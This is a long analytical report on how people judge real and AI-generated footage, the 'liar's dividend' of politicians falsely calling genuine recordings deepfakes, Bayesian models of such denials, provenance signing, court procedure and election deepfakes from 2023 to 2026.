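People doubt some genuine footage more than the rest. *Synthetic Realities*, the test in which people identified only 64% of real clips as real, shows how much a clip's subject can matter. Its 87 participants each judged 36 silent clips, half of them AI-made. They could replay the clips as often as they liked and weren't told how many were fake.

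| Kind of clip | Judged correctly |
|---|---|
| AI, animated from a still image | 79% |
| Real | 64% |
| AI, real footage extended beyond its original frame | 49% |
| AI, generated from a written description | 43% |

Participants leaned slightly towards calling clips real, which contradicts the researchers' conclusion that people have a general bias towards assuming that a video is synthetic. They correctly identified 57% of AI clips, averaged across the three kinds, and wrongly called 36% of real clips AI, which gives a d′ of about 0.54 and a c of about +0.09. Overall, they called about 47% of the clips AI when 50% were. They rejected so many real clips mainly because they weren't good at telling the two apart.

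Participants mistook about half of real nature clips for AI, compared with about 28% of real film and historical clips. They also caught 61% of the nature clips that AI had extended beyond the original frame, compared with 32% of the historical ones. Because they labelled both real and altered nature clips as AI more often, they seem to have needed less evidence to call a landscape AI. Clips generated from text don't fit this pattern, since people caught those most often in film scenes.

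*Synthetic Realities* notes that AI landscapes often look pristine. If so, viewers may have learned to associate perfect scenery with AI, and then doubted real footage that looked perfect. The real clips came from stock and archive collections, and stock footage of nature is usually chosen for its beauty. Viewers might have been more likely to believe shaky phone videos of the same places.

The study used only two clips for each combination of subject and AI method, so one unusual clip could shift a result a good deal. Each method also used a different generator (Google's Veo 3 for text, LTX Video for still images and Wan VACE for extending the frame), so differences between methods could be due to the generators. The data are therefore too limited to support the study's conclusion that realism depends more on context than on the model.

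Doubting a real landscape is harmless, but the same habit is more serious when footage is strangely composed or records something rare or dramatic, because people use these qualities to reject fakes. Viewers have nothing in memory to compare a rare event with, and they can easily imagine why somebody would invent a dramatic one. Unusually striking framing looks planned. There is little direct evidence for this, because researchers usually pick real clips that match their fakes and avoid strange ones.

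Viewers have some reason to suspect dramatic footage, since it probably does include more fakes, but they will still make a lot of mistakes. Suppose three in ten dramatic clips are fake, and viewers have the same error rates as in *Synthetic Realities*. Out of 1,000 such clips, they would reject 171 fakes and 252 real ones, so most of the footage they dismissed would be genuine.

Oddness could also become a less reliable sign of a fake, because it helps people only as long as fakes are odder than real recordings. If deceivers learn to choose believable scenes, as the Pelosi experiment suggests they should, a larger share of the strange clips in circulation will be real. But people who make AI videos for fun or for clicks have good reason to keep making strange ones. Whether oddness remains a useful sign will depend on which group produces more of what people see.

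A recent case from Iran has all three of the risky qualities. Metodo Viral, a website, describes a video from the protests that preceded the war of February 2026. It shows a protester sitting peacefully in the street as heavily armed police advance. The scene recalled the man who stood in front of a column of tanks near Tiananmen Square in 1989. The New York Times confirmed the video was authentic, and there was footage from several angles, but government supporters dismissed it. They had an obvious motive to do so, and nobody can say how many of them honestly doubted the video. Deliberate denial is a separate problem from misjudgement, but each makes the other easier.

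People sometimes doubt real footage even when it shows nothing spectacular. In January 2026 people asked whether AI had made a video of a man named Alex Pretti kicking a US federal officer's vehicle. LatestLY's *Is Video of Alex Pretti Kicking US Federal Vehicle AI-Generated?* (2026), a fact check that relies on reporting by Snopes, concluded that it was authentic. *Face Deepfakes* recounts that people on social media also disbelieved the March 2024 video in which the Princess of Wales announced that she had cancer. Such an announcement isn't unusual, but earlier conspiracy theories about her had led people to doubt it.

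Officials can also mistake real footage for fake when they have no political stake in the answer. Ternovski and colleagues recount how police in Pennsylvania accused a woman of making a deepfake of high school cheerleaders vaping, to get them thrown off their squad. The arresting officer said he had relied on his "naked eye", but forensic experts later found no evidence that anyone had manipulated the video.

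### Whether training can sharpen judgement

If warnings make people suspicious of everything, teaching them what to look for might work better. The table compares three kinds of lesson with the warning used by Ternovski and colleagues.

| What people received | Hit rate | False-alarm rate | Change in d′ | Change in c |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| General warning | 24% → 35% | 24% → 35% | +0.02 | −0.31 |
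| Written tips | 61% → 69% | 16% → 17% | +0.16 | −0.12 |
| Tips with example pictures | 61% → 74% | 16% → 20% | +0.21 | −0.26 |
| Half-hour lesson from an expert | 78% → 86% | 36% → 33% | +0.36 | −0.12 |

The figures in the warning row are the roughest, because the hit rate is for the essential-oils deepfake and the false-alarm rate is for the Romney clip. The row also counts people who neither agreed nor disagreed as not saying "fake".

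The two rows on tips come from Geissler, Robertson and Feuerriegel (2025), in *Designing Effective Digital Literacy Interventions for Boosting Deepfake Discernment*. They gave Americans one of five short lessons about AI images, or none, and then showed them 15 pictures, ten of them fake. The two kinds of tips clearly increased the share of fakes people caught, but a game, practice with feedback and an explanation of how image generators work did not.

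Geissler and colleagues conclude that the lessons didn't make people more sceptical of real images, but their statistical test was inconclusive, so it doesn't rule out an effect. For the tips with pictures, the data are compatible with anything from a fall of one percentage point to a rise of nine in the share of real images people wrongly called fake. In a repeat with 561 people, written tips raised that share from 17% to 22%, and the share of fakes people caught from 68% to 80%. The tips seem to have improved people's judgement a little and also made them more suspicious. In the main experiment the gains were no longer clear after two weeks, though in the repeat the tips with pictures still helped.

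The best evidence that training can help without adding suspicion comes from a study of a half-hour lesson. Kamali, Gerstner and colleagues (2026), in *Generative AI Literacy Training Improves Intelligence Analysts' Discrimination*, tested 32 US government analysts. Each judged 40 pictures, heard an expert go through the typical flaws of AI images, and then judged 40 more. Half the analysts saw the two sets of pictures in reverse order.

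The study's main result is that accuracy on real photographs rose by 14.2 percentage points, but the lesson's true effect was probably much smaller. The 14.2 is how much more one half of the analysts improved than the other half, which also depends on which set of pictures was harder. The study's regression coefficients give a gain of about three points on real photographs and eight on AI images when the same pictures are compared before and after the lesson. The table uses these figures, which agree with the researchers' separate calculation that d′ (the ability to tell real from fake) rose by 0.36 (p = 0.003) while c (the bias towards one answer) hardly changed (p = 0.23). The lesson therefore improved the analysts' judgement without making them less accurate on real photographs, but most of the benefit was in catching fakes.

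The analysts may have kept accepting real pictures because seven of the lesson's 57 examples were genuine photographs with flaws, such as compression marks and uneven focus. These examples taught them that a flaw alone doesn't prove that a picture is AI-made. The same lesson could have helped Tan's participants, who took the creases in real receipts as signs of forgery. In earlier training that Kamali and colleagues review, people got nearly 20 percentage points better at spotting fake faces but five points worse at accepting real ones.

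The analysts were professionals who could look for as long as they liked, and the fakes came from generators of early 2024. Half an hour of training on waxy skin and impossible chairs may not help an ordinary viewer with a video made this autumn. What people learn may also be specific to particular generators. In *From GAN-Based Models to GPT-5* (2026), a study of fake faces, training raised the share of fakes that people caught in nine of ten tests on single images. In the same study, general training led people to reject more real faces in the tests for some generators, but training on one specific generator did not. People watching a video in a feed seldom know which generator made it, if any.

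## When public figures call real recordings fake

A person caught on a genuine recording can exploit the public's doubts by claiming that AI made it. In American experiments from 2021 and 2022, politicians who falsely called a damaging written report fake won back some support, but those who falsely called a damaging video a deepfake mostly didn't. A smaller German experiment from 2024 found that denial can work against video too, at least compared with apologising. In theory, denials should work better when people think that fakes are more common and AI is more capable.

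### The liar's dividend

The legal scholars Bobby Chesney and Danielle Citron introduced the term "liar's dividend" in a 2019 California Law Review article. They argued that once people know convincing fakes exist, anyone confronted with a genuine recording can benefit by claiming it is fake. That person's supporters can make the claim too, as *Deepfakes and Democracy (Theory)* points out (not to be confused with Cavedon-Taylor's similarly titled work).

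A public figure can respond to a genuine, damaging recording by saying that AI made it. Most people can't tell by looking or listening whether that's true, so they weigh the denial against their beliefs about AI, the public figure and how common fakes are. Some begin to doubt the recording, and the public figure keeps support that would otherwise have been lost. The lie doesn't have to convince anyone that the recording is fake, because an unsure voter may stay loyal.

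Public figures were calling real recordings fake before good deepfakes existed. *The Liar's Dividend* (Schiff, Schiff and Bueno, 2024) describes two cases from 2017. Alfonso Dastis, then Spain's foreign minister, responded to pictures of police violence in Catalonia by saying that he had seen fake photos dating back to 2012 and that people should be patient. This cast doubt on all the pictures without identifying any particular one as fake. Jim Fouts, an American mayor, was more aggressive about recordings in which he made derogatory comments about women and Black people. He called them "phony, engineered tapes" and accused his opponents of releasing them to disrupt a Martin Luther King Day ceremony. In both cases, experts had confirmed that the material was real.

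The person who calls a photo or video fake is not always the person shown in it. In August 2024, Donald Trump claimed that Kamala Harris's campaign had used AI to invent the crowd in a photograph of her rally at Detroit's airport. Other cameras had recorded the same crowd, so the claim was easy to refute. According to Schiff and colleagues, an allegation that a video of Gabon's president looking healthy was a deepfake helped set off a failed coup there.

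Some denials may also be true. Schiff and colleagues mention sex videos that allegedly showed a Malaysian deputy minister and a Brazilian governor, and people still disputed whether either was authentic. An outsider can't tell whether such a politician is benefiting from the liar's dividend or is the victim of a forgery, and this uncertainty makes a false denial worth trying.

### How much a denial should count

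Bayes' rule shows how the audience's beliefs affect a denial. It is easiest to follow in odds, where a 25% chance of being fake is odds of 1 to 3:

odds of a fake after the denial = odds before × A × D

A is how often a fake would look this convincing divided by how often a genuine recording would. It is 1 if AI can match reality perfectly and close to 0 if AI usually fails. D is how often people deny fake recordings divided by how often they deny genuine ones.

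Suppose a recording shows a governor promising a contract to a donor, and the governor says AI made it. A viewer assumes that an innocent politician would always deny such a recording and a guilty one would deny it half the time, so D is 2. The viewer also thinks AI can imitate real recordings perfectly, so A is 1.

If the viewer believes that one in 100 such recordings is fake, the odds of a fake start at 1 to 99. The denial doubles them to 2 to 99, which raises the chance of a fake from 1% to 2%. If the viewer believes that three in ten are fake, the odds start at 3 to 7 and the denial doubles them to 6 to 7, which raises the chance from 30% to 46%. The governor's denial of the same recording therefore adds one percentage point of doubt in the first case and 16 in the second.

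A viewer's beliefs about what AI can do matter as much. The table gives the chance that a recording is fake after the public figure denies it, for a viewer who thinks AI can always match reality and for one who thinks only one fake in ten would look this convincing.

| Share of such recordings believed fake | One fake in ten would look this convincing | Every fake would |
|---|---|---|
| 1 in 100 | 0.2% | 2% |
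| 3 in 10 | 8% | 46% |

Viewers also start out more suspicious of a genuine recording when it shows someone saying or doing something out of character, as many did with the Romney abortion clip. A politician can therefore deny a surprising remark more easily than an expected one.

If guilty politicians always deny real recordings, a denial should stop persuading viewers. D would then be 1, and a viewer who began at 30% would stay there. But silence would look worse than a denial, because an innocent politician would have spoken up, so every politician would have a reason to deny any recording. Viewers who believe fakes are common would still have that doubt.

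### Doubt about unsigned recordings

Darapaneni, Padmaja and Chaithra (2026), in *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI*, a textbook published in October, also treat the liar's dividend as an inference. Their version leaves out the denial itself. It starts from a recording that has passed a check by an automatic detector, and asks how likely it is to be genuine if it has no signature, meaning a tamper-evident record of origin that a camera or app attaches to the file:

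chance that it is genuine = G ÷ (G + F), where G = (1 − π)(1 − c)(1 − f) and F = π(1 − s)

π is the share of political recordings that are fake, c is the share of genuine recordings that carry a signature, s is the share of fakes that the detector catches, and f is the share of genuine recordings that it wrongly flags. G is the share of all recordings that are genuine, unsigned and not flagged by the detector, and F is the share that are fake, unsigned and not flagged. Darapaneni and colleagues define the dividend as the remaining chance that the recording is fake. They set f at 5%. The table shows how likely an unsigned recording is to be genuine when three in ten recordings are fake.

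| Genuine recordings that carry a signature | Detector catches 70% of fakes | Detector catches 90% of fakes |
|---|---|---|
| None | 88% | 96% |
| Half | 79% | 92% |
| Nine in ten | 42% | 69% |

Signing genuine recordings makes unsigned ones less credible, because the signed recordings leave the unsigned group while all the fakes stay in it. Darapaneni and colleagues think this is how the system should work. In their view, nobody could plausibly deny a signed recording, people would have a reason to doubt an unsigned one, and campaigns would sign everything they wanted people to believe.

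That is a good argument for a candidate's own speeches, but damaging recordings usually come from someone else, such as a guest with a phone or an aide who leaks a call. Recordings can also lose their signatures when they are shared. According to the same book, WhatsApp strips such data by default. With the better detector, the chance that an unsigned recording is fake rises from 4% when nobody signs to 31% when nine in ten genuine recordings are signed. A denial that doubles the odds that the recording is fake would then raise the 4% to 8%, or the 31% to 47%. Widespread signing could therefore help politicians prove that their own recordings are genuine, but also help them deny genuine recordings that are unsigned.

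The equation assumes that nobody can forge a signature and that voters update their beliefs by Bayes' rule. Darapaneni and colleagues themselves doubt the second assumption. They cite research in which fabricated content persuaded few people, and conclude that the main harm may be that people feel free to disbelieve genuine recordings. Experiments are needed to find out how real audiences respond to a denial.

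### Five experiments with real scandals

Schiff and colleagues ran five survey experiments on a total of 15,287 American adults between February 2021 and November 2022. They used real scandals in which a politician had said something insensitive or embarrassing, mostly about race, ethnicity or gender. *Supporting Material for “The Liar’s Dividend”*, the study's supplement, names the four politicians as Democrats Jesse Jackson and John Murtha and Republicans Tim James and Todd Akin. The researchers chose politicians who neither held nor sought office at the time, to avoid influencing a real vote.

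Each participant saw one of the scandals at random. In the first experiment (2,503 people, February 2021) and the fourth (4,432 people, November 2022), some watched a video clip of about ten seconds and others read a transcript of it. The other three experiments used text only. Participants then saw either no response from the politician or a false claim that the story or video was fake. The researchers wrote these denials themselves, taking Dastis and Fouts as models:

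- An uncertainty denial stresses that nobody can tell what is true any more.
- A rallying denial blames the politician's opponents and asks supporters to stand together.

Participants then rated how willing they would be to support the politician, defend them against critics, vote for them and donate to them. The researchers combined the four ratings into one score. The table shows, in standard deviations, how much each denial raised that score compared with silence.

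| Denial | Text, 2021 | Text, 2022 | Video, 2021 | Video, 2022 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Uncertainty | 0.19 | 0.24 | No clear effect | No clear effect |
| Rallying | 0.15 | 0.21 | No clear effect | 0.14 |

Effects of 0.15 to 0.24 are modest but politically useful. In the 2021 text group, 44% of people who saw no response said they wouldn't support the politician, compared with 32% to 34% of those who read a denial, a difference of 10 to 12 percentage points after a single statement.

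Rallying denials and uncertainty denials both worked on nearly everybody, although the researchers had expected rallying to work mainly on the politician's own party and uncertainty mainly on independents. Rallying raised support by 0.28 standard deviations among people who shared the politician's party and by 0.17 among those on the other side. But many of the opponents moved only from strong disapproval to ordinary disapproval, which may not change their vote.

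It is less clear whether the denials worked by making people doubt the story. Three of the experiments found no significant effect on belief, but their question was ambiguous because "the story" could have meant the scandal or the politician's claim. The fifth experiment (2,838 people) asked whether the politician really said the offensive words. Among people who saw no response, 44% believed the politician had, compared with 36% after an uncertainty denial and 35% after a rallying one. Some of the gain in support may have had nothing to do with belief. Schiff and colleagues suggest that a denial could make a politician look like a fighter, or like someone who shares the voter's distrust of the media.

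The third experiment (2,996 people) is the most important for judging what deepfakes have added. It compared an uncertainty denial with an apology and with a plain denial that didn't mention misinformation, which is a response politicians could use before deepfakes existed. The uncertainty denial won 0.10 standard deviations more support than the apology. The plain denial did not clearly win more support than the apology, but the gap between the two denials was only 0.06 and could easily be due to chance (p = 0.167). The experiment shows that lying can win more support than apologising, but not that mentioning fakes makes the lie more effective. Schiff and colleagues note that plain denials may also work better now that people know about fakes.

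Fact-checks may help. In the second experiment (2,518 people), a statement rejecting the politician's claim eliminated the gain from an uncertainty denial. That gain was only 0.08 standard deviations without the statement, so this was an easy test of fact-checking.

The design may also exaggerate the effect, because participants read the denial straight after the scandal. A real denial may come days later, and journalists and opponents will answer it. But the study used minor scandals about past politicians, and a denial could well help a sitting president with friendly media more.

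### Whether video still gives protection

Schiff and colleagues found it somewhat reassuring that denials had only weak effects against video, and recommended using video evidence wherever possible to expose misconduct. But their data suggest that video's advantage was already shrinking. The share of participants who hadn't heard of deepfakes fell from 22% in the 2021 experiment to 8% in November 2022, when the rallying denial worked against video. According to the supplement, the rallying denial's effect on video that year was statistically indistinguishable from its effect on text.

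Growing awareness fits the Bayesian account, but there are other possible explanations. The later experiment ran just after the midterm elections, when partisan feeling was high. It also recruited through a different survey company, and only 12% of its sample were Republicans, compared with 28% of the population. The wording of the denials could matter too, since it is easier to call a written story false than to claim that somebody went to the trouble of making a deepfake.

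Grohmann, Halle and Appel (2026), in *Deepfake! A Liar's Dividend for Audiovisual Material*, tested video again in early 2024. They showed a German sample one of two genuine clips, each of an American state politician slurring words and pausing during a speech. The politicians were Dade Phelan, the Republican speaker of the Texas House, and Robin Comey, a Democratic representative in Connecticut. Participants imagined finding the clip on social media with the claim that the politician was drunk. They then read either an apology or a statement that the video was a deepfake, both invented by the researchers.

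Falsely claiming a deepfake led to higher ratings of leadership ability than apologising did. On a seven-point scale, Phelan scored 4.39 after the claim and 2.97 after an apology, while Comey scored 4.07 and 3.01. Participants also rated how likely the video was to be technically manipulated, from 1 (not manipulated) through 4 (undecided) to 7 (manipulated). The deepfake claim raised this rating from 4.09 to 5.21 for Phelan and from 3.32 to 4.12 for Comey.

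Grohmann and colleagues conclude that Schiff's team was too quick to call deepfake claims ineffective against video, but the two experiments used different comparisons. Schiff's team compared the denial with silence, while Grohmann's team compared it with an apology, which amounts to admitting to being drunk at work. Part of the difference in results must come from the harm the apology did to the politician. Only about a sixth of the gain in leadership ratings (0.20 of 1.22 points) came through the belief that the video was fake, so most of it probably came from not admitting to being drunk.

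The sample was also small. Its 182 participants, mostly students, couldn't vote for either politician and had little reason to know how Phelan or Comey normally talks. A voter in Texas could compare the clip with years of other speeches. The experiment is therefore a good model of how people judge strangers, but not their own representatives.

People who had just read Phelan's apology, which apparently confirmed that his video was real, still rated it 4.09 on average, almost exactly undecided about whether anyone had tampered with it. His slurred speech and odd pauses may be why, since a poor voice clone or lip-sync might also produce them.

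The protection that Schiff and colleagues found in 2021 has therefore probably weakened, but nobody has measured by how much. An experiment could test how current audiences respond to silence, an apology, a plain denial and a denial that blames AI, for text, audio and video. Audio matters because the recordings that Fouts disowned were audio, and neither team tested it.

### A denial that failed in Sudan

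The experiments used invented denials, but the Sudanese politician Mubarak Ardol made a real one in July 2023, a few months after war broke out between Sudan's army and the Rapid Support Forces, a paramilitary group. Somebody had leaked a recording of Ardol and two others discussing the 2018 revolution and well-known political leaders in terms that caused a scandal. On July 16, Ardol posted a joint statement with one of the others, saying that AI had generated the recording. He argued that samples of their voices were publicly available and that anyone's voice was now easy to imitate. Investigations later found that the recording was authentic.

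Mohamed (2025), in *Perceived and Actual AI Deepfakes*, collected 105 of the most-liked replies to Ardol's post on X. Of these, 91.4% distrusted what he said and only 1.9% (two replies) believed him. Mohamed labelled each distrustful reply with one to three reasons. The most common was disbelief that AI could have done it (35.2% of labels), followed by calls for Ardol to take responsibility (23.4%) and distrust of Ardol himself (16.4%). The percentages match 45 of 128 labels across 96 distrustful replies, so nearly half of those replies argued that AI couldn't have made the recording.

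They pointed out that the recording had several speakers, overlapping voices, inside jokes and local slang. One commenter gave the times at which two voices overlapped and said that AI would struggle to do this "at this stage". Commenters like this one thought that very few fakes could sound so convincing. As the earlier table shows, a denial is then almost no evidence that a recording is fake, however common fakes are.

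This was a reasonable argument in 2023, but it will stop working as generators get better at producing overlapping voices. Google's Veo 3, for instance, can already produce speech and background noise together. Someone who still relies on the argument after that will make the opposite mistake and accept forgeries because they sound too complicated to be fake. The inside jokes and slang are better evidence, because a forger needs to know the people involved to get them right. They are not conclusive, since a rival from the same circle would know the jokes too.

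Commenters can also correctly judge a recording to be real for reasons unrelated to the recording. Some said that Ardol's character was already well known, and others that he wasn't important enough for anyone to bother faking. The most-liked replies under an unpopular politician's post will mostly come from people who dislike him. Mohamed's figures therefore show that the denial failed with a hostile audience, but they are weak evidence about Sudanese people in general.

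Mohamed's comparison case was an actual deepfake. In March 2024 the broadcaster Jonny Gould shared a voice recording in which al-Burhan seemed to plan an attack on civilians and order soldiers to occupy their homes. The Sudanese fact-checking organisation Beam Reports found that AI had generated it. Of 106 replies, 82.1% expressed distrust of the post and 9.4% expressed trust. The reasons for distrust mostly concerned the source (37% of labels) or facts in the post that seemed wrong (19.2%). Only 10.3% of labels concerned AI, or about one distrustful reply in six.

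| | Ardol's denial | Gould's deepfake |
|---|---|---|
| The recording | Genuine | AI-generated |
| Replies that distrusted the post | 91.4% | 82.1% |
| Replies that trusted the post | 1.9% | 9.4% |
| Labels about AI | 35.2% | 10.3% |
| Labels about distrust of the source | 16.4% | 37% |

People who distrusted Ardol's post believed the real recording, but some who distrusted Gould's post also believed the fake one. The replies to Gould therefore show less good judgement than they appear to. In 16.4% of the labels on the Gould post, supporters of the army accepted the fake recording of its commander, al-Burhan, as real and disputed only what it meant. One said that al-Burhan was right to want soldiers in buildings near military sites, because the enemy would bomb them first.

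Mohamed concludes that people judged mainly by their political views and by who was speaking, and would be vulnerable to a realistic fake from a source they liked. High rates of distrust are therefore a poor guide to how well people detect AI. People mostly discussed AI in their replies when somebody had already brought it up. Readers argued about AI in response to Ardol's post, which claimed that a recording was AI-generated, but they argued about Gould when he presented his recording as real.

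Early in the same war, supporters of the army claimed that Hemedti was dead and that every later sign of life was fake. They said that footage of him was AI-generated, or that it showed a twin or a humanoid robot. Detection tools contradicted the claim that the footage was AI-generated. In a Beam Reports survey that Mohamed cites, 378 people had seen a video of Hemedti after hearing that he had died, and only 52.6% of them believed it was real. Many people had wanted the news of his death to be true. In 2023, Sudanese people heard both that AI couldn't imitate a conversation between politicians and that it could fake months of television appearances by a dead general. Which claim they believed seems to have depended partly on whom they wanted to discredit.

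### The same claim in court

Claiming that a real recording is fake can also help a party in court, even if the judge rejects the claim, because checking a recording takes time and money. The Brennan Center, a US law and policy institute, reports that Tesla's lawyers argued that Elon Musk's past remarks about the safety of self-driving cars should not be used in court because the recordings could be deepfakes. A lawyer can raise that possibility in one sentence, but ruling it out may require original files, platform records and expert witnesses.

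*Synthetic Doubt and the Integrity of Digital Proof* (Dashti, 2026) examines how the International Criminal Court (ICC) should handle objections that recordings are fake. The court tries war crimes and crimes against humanity, and much of its evidence now comes from phones and social media. Its 2017 arrest warrant for the Libyan commander Mahmoud al-Werfalli relied on online videos of alleged executions. Dashti's proposal is for future cases, since no ICC judges have yet had to decide a fully argued objection that such a video was AI-generated.

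A court can handle a dispute over whether a recording is real in three steps. First, the side offering the recording explains where it came from, how investigators collected and stored it, and what other evidence supports it. The more the case depends on the recording, the more thorough this explanation has to be. Second, the objecting side gives a concrete reason for doubt, such as a missing original, conflicting versions of the file, or a detector alert about a particular face or stretch of sound. Saying that videos can be faked is not enough. Third, if the reason is good enough, the judges choose a proportionate response. They might order the other side to hand over files, call an expert, give the recording less weight or, in rare cases, exclude it.

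The claim that videos can be faked is equally true of every video, so under Bayes' rule it doesn't change the odds that a particular one is fake. A missing original or a mismatched voice can change those odds because it is evidence about that video.

The main objection is that the court's founding treaty puts the burden of proof on the prosecution and forbids the court from shifting it to the accused. Dashti replies that the accused would have to give a reason for challenging the recording but not prove it. If they gave none, the recording wouldn't automatically count as genuine, and the judges could still find it weak. The court already requires defendants to give notice if they plan to use an alibi, and that doesn't oblige them to prove their innocence.

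The reply works only if the threshold stays low. A defence team may be unable to name a specific flaw because the prosecution holds the original file, and Dashti says judges should then consider ordering disclosure before dismissing the objection. If a defendant had to hire a forensic expert just to be heard, the rule would come close to shifting the burden to the defence. But requiring full authentication of every clip could also do harm by excluding the only footage of a massacre, because the villager who filmed it can't produce a laboratory report.

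Dashti and Darapaneni's team seem to disagree about recordings without a signature. Darapaneni and colleagues treat a missing signature as evidence of a fake once most genuine recordings have one. Dashti treats it as normally neutral, especially for older, reposted or conflict-zone footage. Both views fit the equation if c is the share of signed files among genuine recordings of the same kind. That share may one day approach 100% for a party's official videos, but it is close to zero for phone footage from 2017, so the judges could infer almost nothing from a missing signature on the al-Werfalli videos. If they used the figure for official videos instead, they would doubt genuine evidence because the witnesses' equipment didn't sign it.

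## What elections from 2023 to 2026 show

Between 2023 and 2025, four realistic fakes became well known because they appeared within days of a vote. Each was exposed within about a day, usually after the person shown denied it. In the 2026 US midterm elections, campaigns spent far more on AI-made ads than ever before, and many of those ads showed scenes that few viewers could mistake for a recording. Nobody has shown that a fake changed the result of any of these elections. But experiments suggest that a fake can hurt a politician even when most viewers don't believe it, and every list of election fakes leaves out the ones nobody caught.

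### Four fakes on the eve of a vote

| | Slovakia, parliament, 2023 | New Hampshire, Democratic primary, 2024 | Buenos Aires, city legislature, 2025 | Ireland, president, 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| What it showed | Audio of the party leader Michal Šimečka and a journalist discussing how to rig the vote | Joe Biden's voice in automated phone calls, telling Democrats to save their vote for November | Video of the former president Mauricio Macri saying his party had withdrawn its lead candidate in favour of a rival | Video of a television news bulletin in which Catherine Connolly quits the race |
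| How plausible it was | Vote-buying is a familiar accusation in Slovakia | Strange advice, but Biden's name wasn't on the ballot | The two parties had been allies | Another candidate had quit that month |
| Time before the vote | Two days | Two days | The night before | Three days |
| What exposed it | Denials, then signs of AI in the sound | The odd message and a misleading caller ID | Denials from Macri and his party | Connolly's denial |
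| Who acted, and how fast | Both speakers at once, then fact-checkers at the news agency AFP | The state's attorney general, who announced an investigation the next day | Macri's party the same night, then the city's electoral tribunal, which ordered the posts removed | Connolly and the broadcaster within about a day, and Facebook's owner, Meta, removed it |
| Result | Šimečka's party came second | Biden won | Macri's party came third | Connolly won |

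Nobody measured an effect on votes in any of the four cases.

Recent politics made both withdrawal stories easier to believe. Jim Gavin, the candidate of the governing party Fianna Fáil, had pulled out of the Irish race about two weeks before the false bulletin, so viewers had just seen news of a real withdrawal. Macri's party had backed Javier Milei for president in 2023, so it was conceivable that Macri would now ask people to vote for Milei's candidate.

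The Biden call made less sense, since voting in a primary doesn't stop anyone from voting in November. But his party was disputing the date of the primary with New Hampshire, so his supporters had to write his name in. A voter who half remembered this might have believed that Biden wanted people to stay at home. The caller ID misled people, as the blue checks on the Pentagon picture had, because it showed the number of a former state party chair who supported Biden but had nothing to do with the calls.

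In three of the four cases, a denial from the person shown was the first good evidence of a fake. Connolly's denial was strong evidence because she knew better than anyone whether she was still running and had no reason to lie. Šimečka's was much weaker, since a politician who really had discussed rigging a vote would also deny it. Listeners couldn't check a private conversation, and the fact-checkers could offer only technical signs of fakery, which better voice generators would remove. The Slovak recording is therefore the best guide of the four to what a forger might try next.

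The timing also made it harder to reply. Slovakia has a 48-hour silence before polling day, when the media and politicians are supposed to stop campaigning, and Argentina has a similar rule. Both fakes appeared during these periods. Even a fast denial may reach few of the people who encountered the fake, and there is no count of how many encountered both.

### Four types of political fake

Most political fakes aren't meant to deceive anyone. *Scrutinizing the Many Faces of Political Deepfakes* (Wack, Walker and colleagues, 2025) sorts them by whether they are realistic and whether they portray the person positively or negatively. The table shows the four types, with examples and each type's share of 70 fakes from the 2024 US presidential election.

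| | Negative | Positive |
|---|---|---|
| Realistic | Darkfake, such as an invented affair (11.6%) | Glowfake, such as a powerful speech the candidate never gave (10.1%) |
| Unrealistic | Foefake, such as an opponent as Darth Vader (34.8%) | Fanfake, such as a candidate as a superhero (43.5%) |

The shares match 8, 7, 24 and 30 fakes, which total 69, so one fake presumably went unclassified. Wack and colleagues report that people were no more likely to use new AI tools for darkfakes than older editing techniques. This comparison rests on about eight darkfakes, so it is weak evidence about what the new tools are good for.

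"Realistic" can mean that a fake looks like a recording or that the event it shows could have happened. NPR (2024) describes a video in which Indonesia's former dictator Suharto endorses candidates of the party Golkar. Suharto died in 2008, so anybody who knows that can tell the video isn't a recording, however lifelike it looks. Such a fake may have an overwhelming implausibility cue even if it has no artifacts. Wack and colleagues mostly judge realism by whether the event could have happened, since their unrealistic types show "obviously fictional scenarios". A plausible fake is therefore either a darkfake or a glowfake in their classification.

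### AI ads in the 2026 midterms

The Wesleyan Media Project, a university group that tracks political advertising, looks for AI-made ads by following news reports, searching for AI disclaimers and watching for AI visuals. The group's *Majority of Ads and Spending Are Pro-Republican* (2026) gives its counts for May and early September. *Political campaigns have poured $137 million on AI-made ads* (Rogelberg, 2026) reports the October count, and *Political campaigns spent $187 million promoting AI-generated ads in the 2026 midterms* (Deck, 2026) gives a total from after the election.

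| Counted by | Ads | Spending | Republican share of ads | Ads without an AI disclaimer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| May | 33 | About $20 million | – | – |
| Early September | 164 | Just under $80 million | 80% | 69% |
| October 11 | 220 | Over $137 million | 81% | Over 70% |
| After the election | – | $187 million | 90% | – |

In the 2024 campaigns the group had detected less than $50,000 in spending on AI ads. But Dale Leal (2026), in *Political ads made with AI break into the midterms campaign*, puts all campaign advertising at more than $10 billion, so AI ads made up less than 2% of the money.

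Not all of the 220 ads are fakes in this report's sense. Rogelberg notes that AI may only have replaced stock footage, such as a shot of a handshake, and some ads show no real person. One from Bruce Blakeman, the Republican candidate for governor of New York, has a Tooth Fairy who can't afford to pay children. Others are fanfakes. *Campaigns spent millions on AI in election advertising* (Amos, 2026) mentions fanfakes of Spencer Pratt, who ran for mayor of Los Angeles, as Batman, and of Steve Hilton, who ran for governor of California, as a gladiator.

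Attack ads ranged from the absurd to the believable. A primary ad from Texas's attorney general, Ken Paxton, showed his Republican rival, Senator John Cornyn, dancing with the Democrat Jasmine Crockett. Deseret News (2026) calls it "obviously fabricated". *The AI attack-ad nightmare is coming true* (Solender, 2026) describes many of the later ads, and *More Than $137 Million Has Been Spent on AI-Generated Political Ads* (Walker, 2026) describes one about Kathy Hochul, the governor of New York. The table compares five attacks on Democrats.

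| Person shown | Invented scene | Could it have happened? | Notice about AI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Senator Jon Ossoff, Georgia | Having beauty treatments | Easily | None |
| Governor Kathy Hochul, New York | Walking with New York City's mayor and telling him not to say "affordable" | Easily | None |
| Abdul El-Sayed, Michigan | Playing a board game that has a "Death to America" card | Hardly | Written and spoken |
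| Governor Josh Shapiro, Pennsylvania | Boasting that data centres gave him $5 million | Hardly | He says that the ad was made with AI |
| James Talarico, Texas | Rewriting Genesis and drawing in a Bible | Hardly | On screen, at 20 seconds |

The three ads that a viewer could reject by common sense carried a notice that AI made them, and the two believable ones didn't. Journalists picked these five ads because they were striking, so they can't establish a pattern. There is still reason to expect one, because a notice does little to weaken a caricature but removes most of the force of a scene meant to pass for a recording.

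According to Solender, four states prohibit some uses of deepfakes in political ads, 27 more require some form of disclosure, and no federal law deals with AI ads. Georgia did not require a notice on the Ossoff ads. Where the rules are stricter for deceptive ads than for satire, campaigns have a reason to call an ad satire, as Blakeman's campaign did when New York Democrats complained that an ad lacked the required label.

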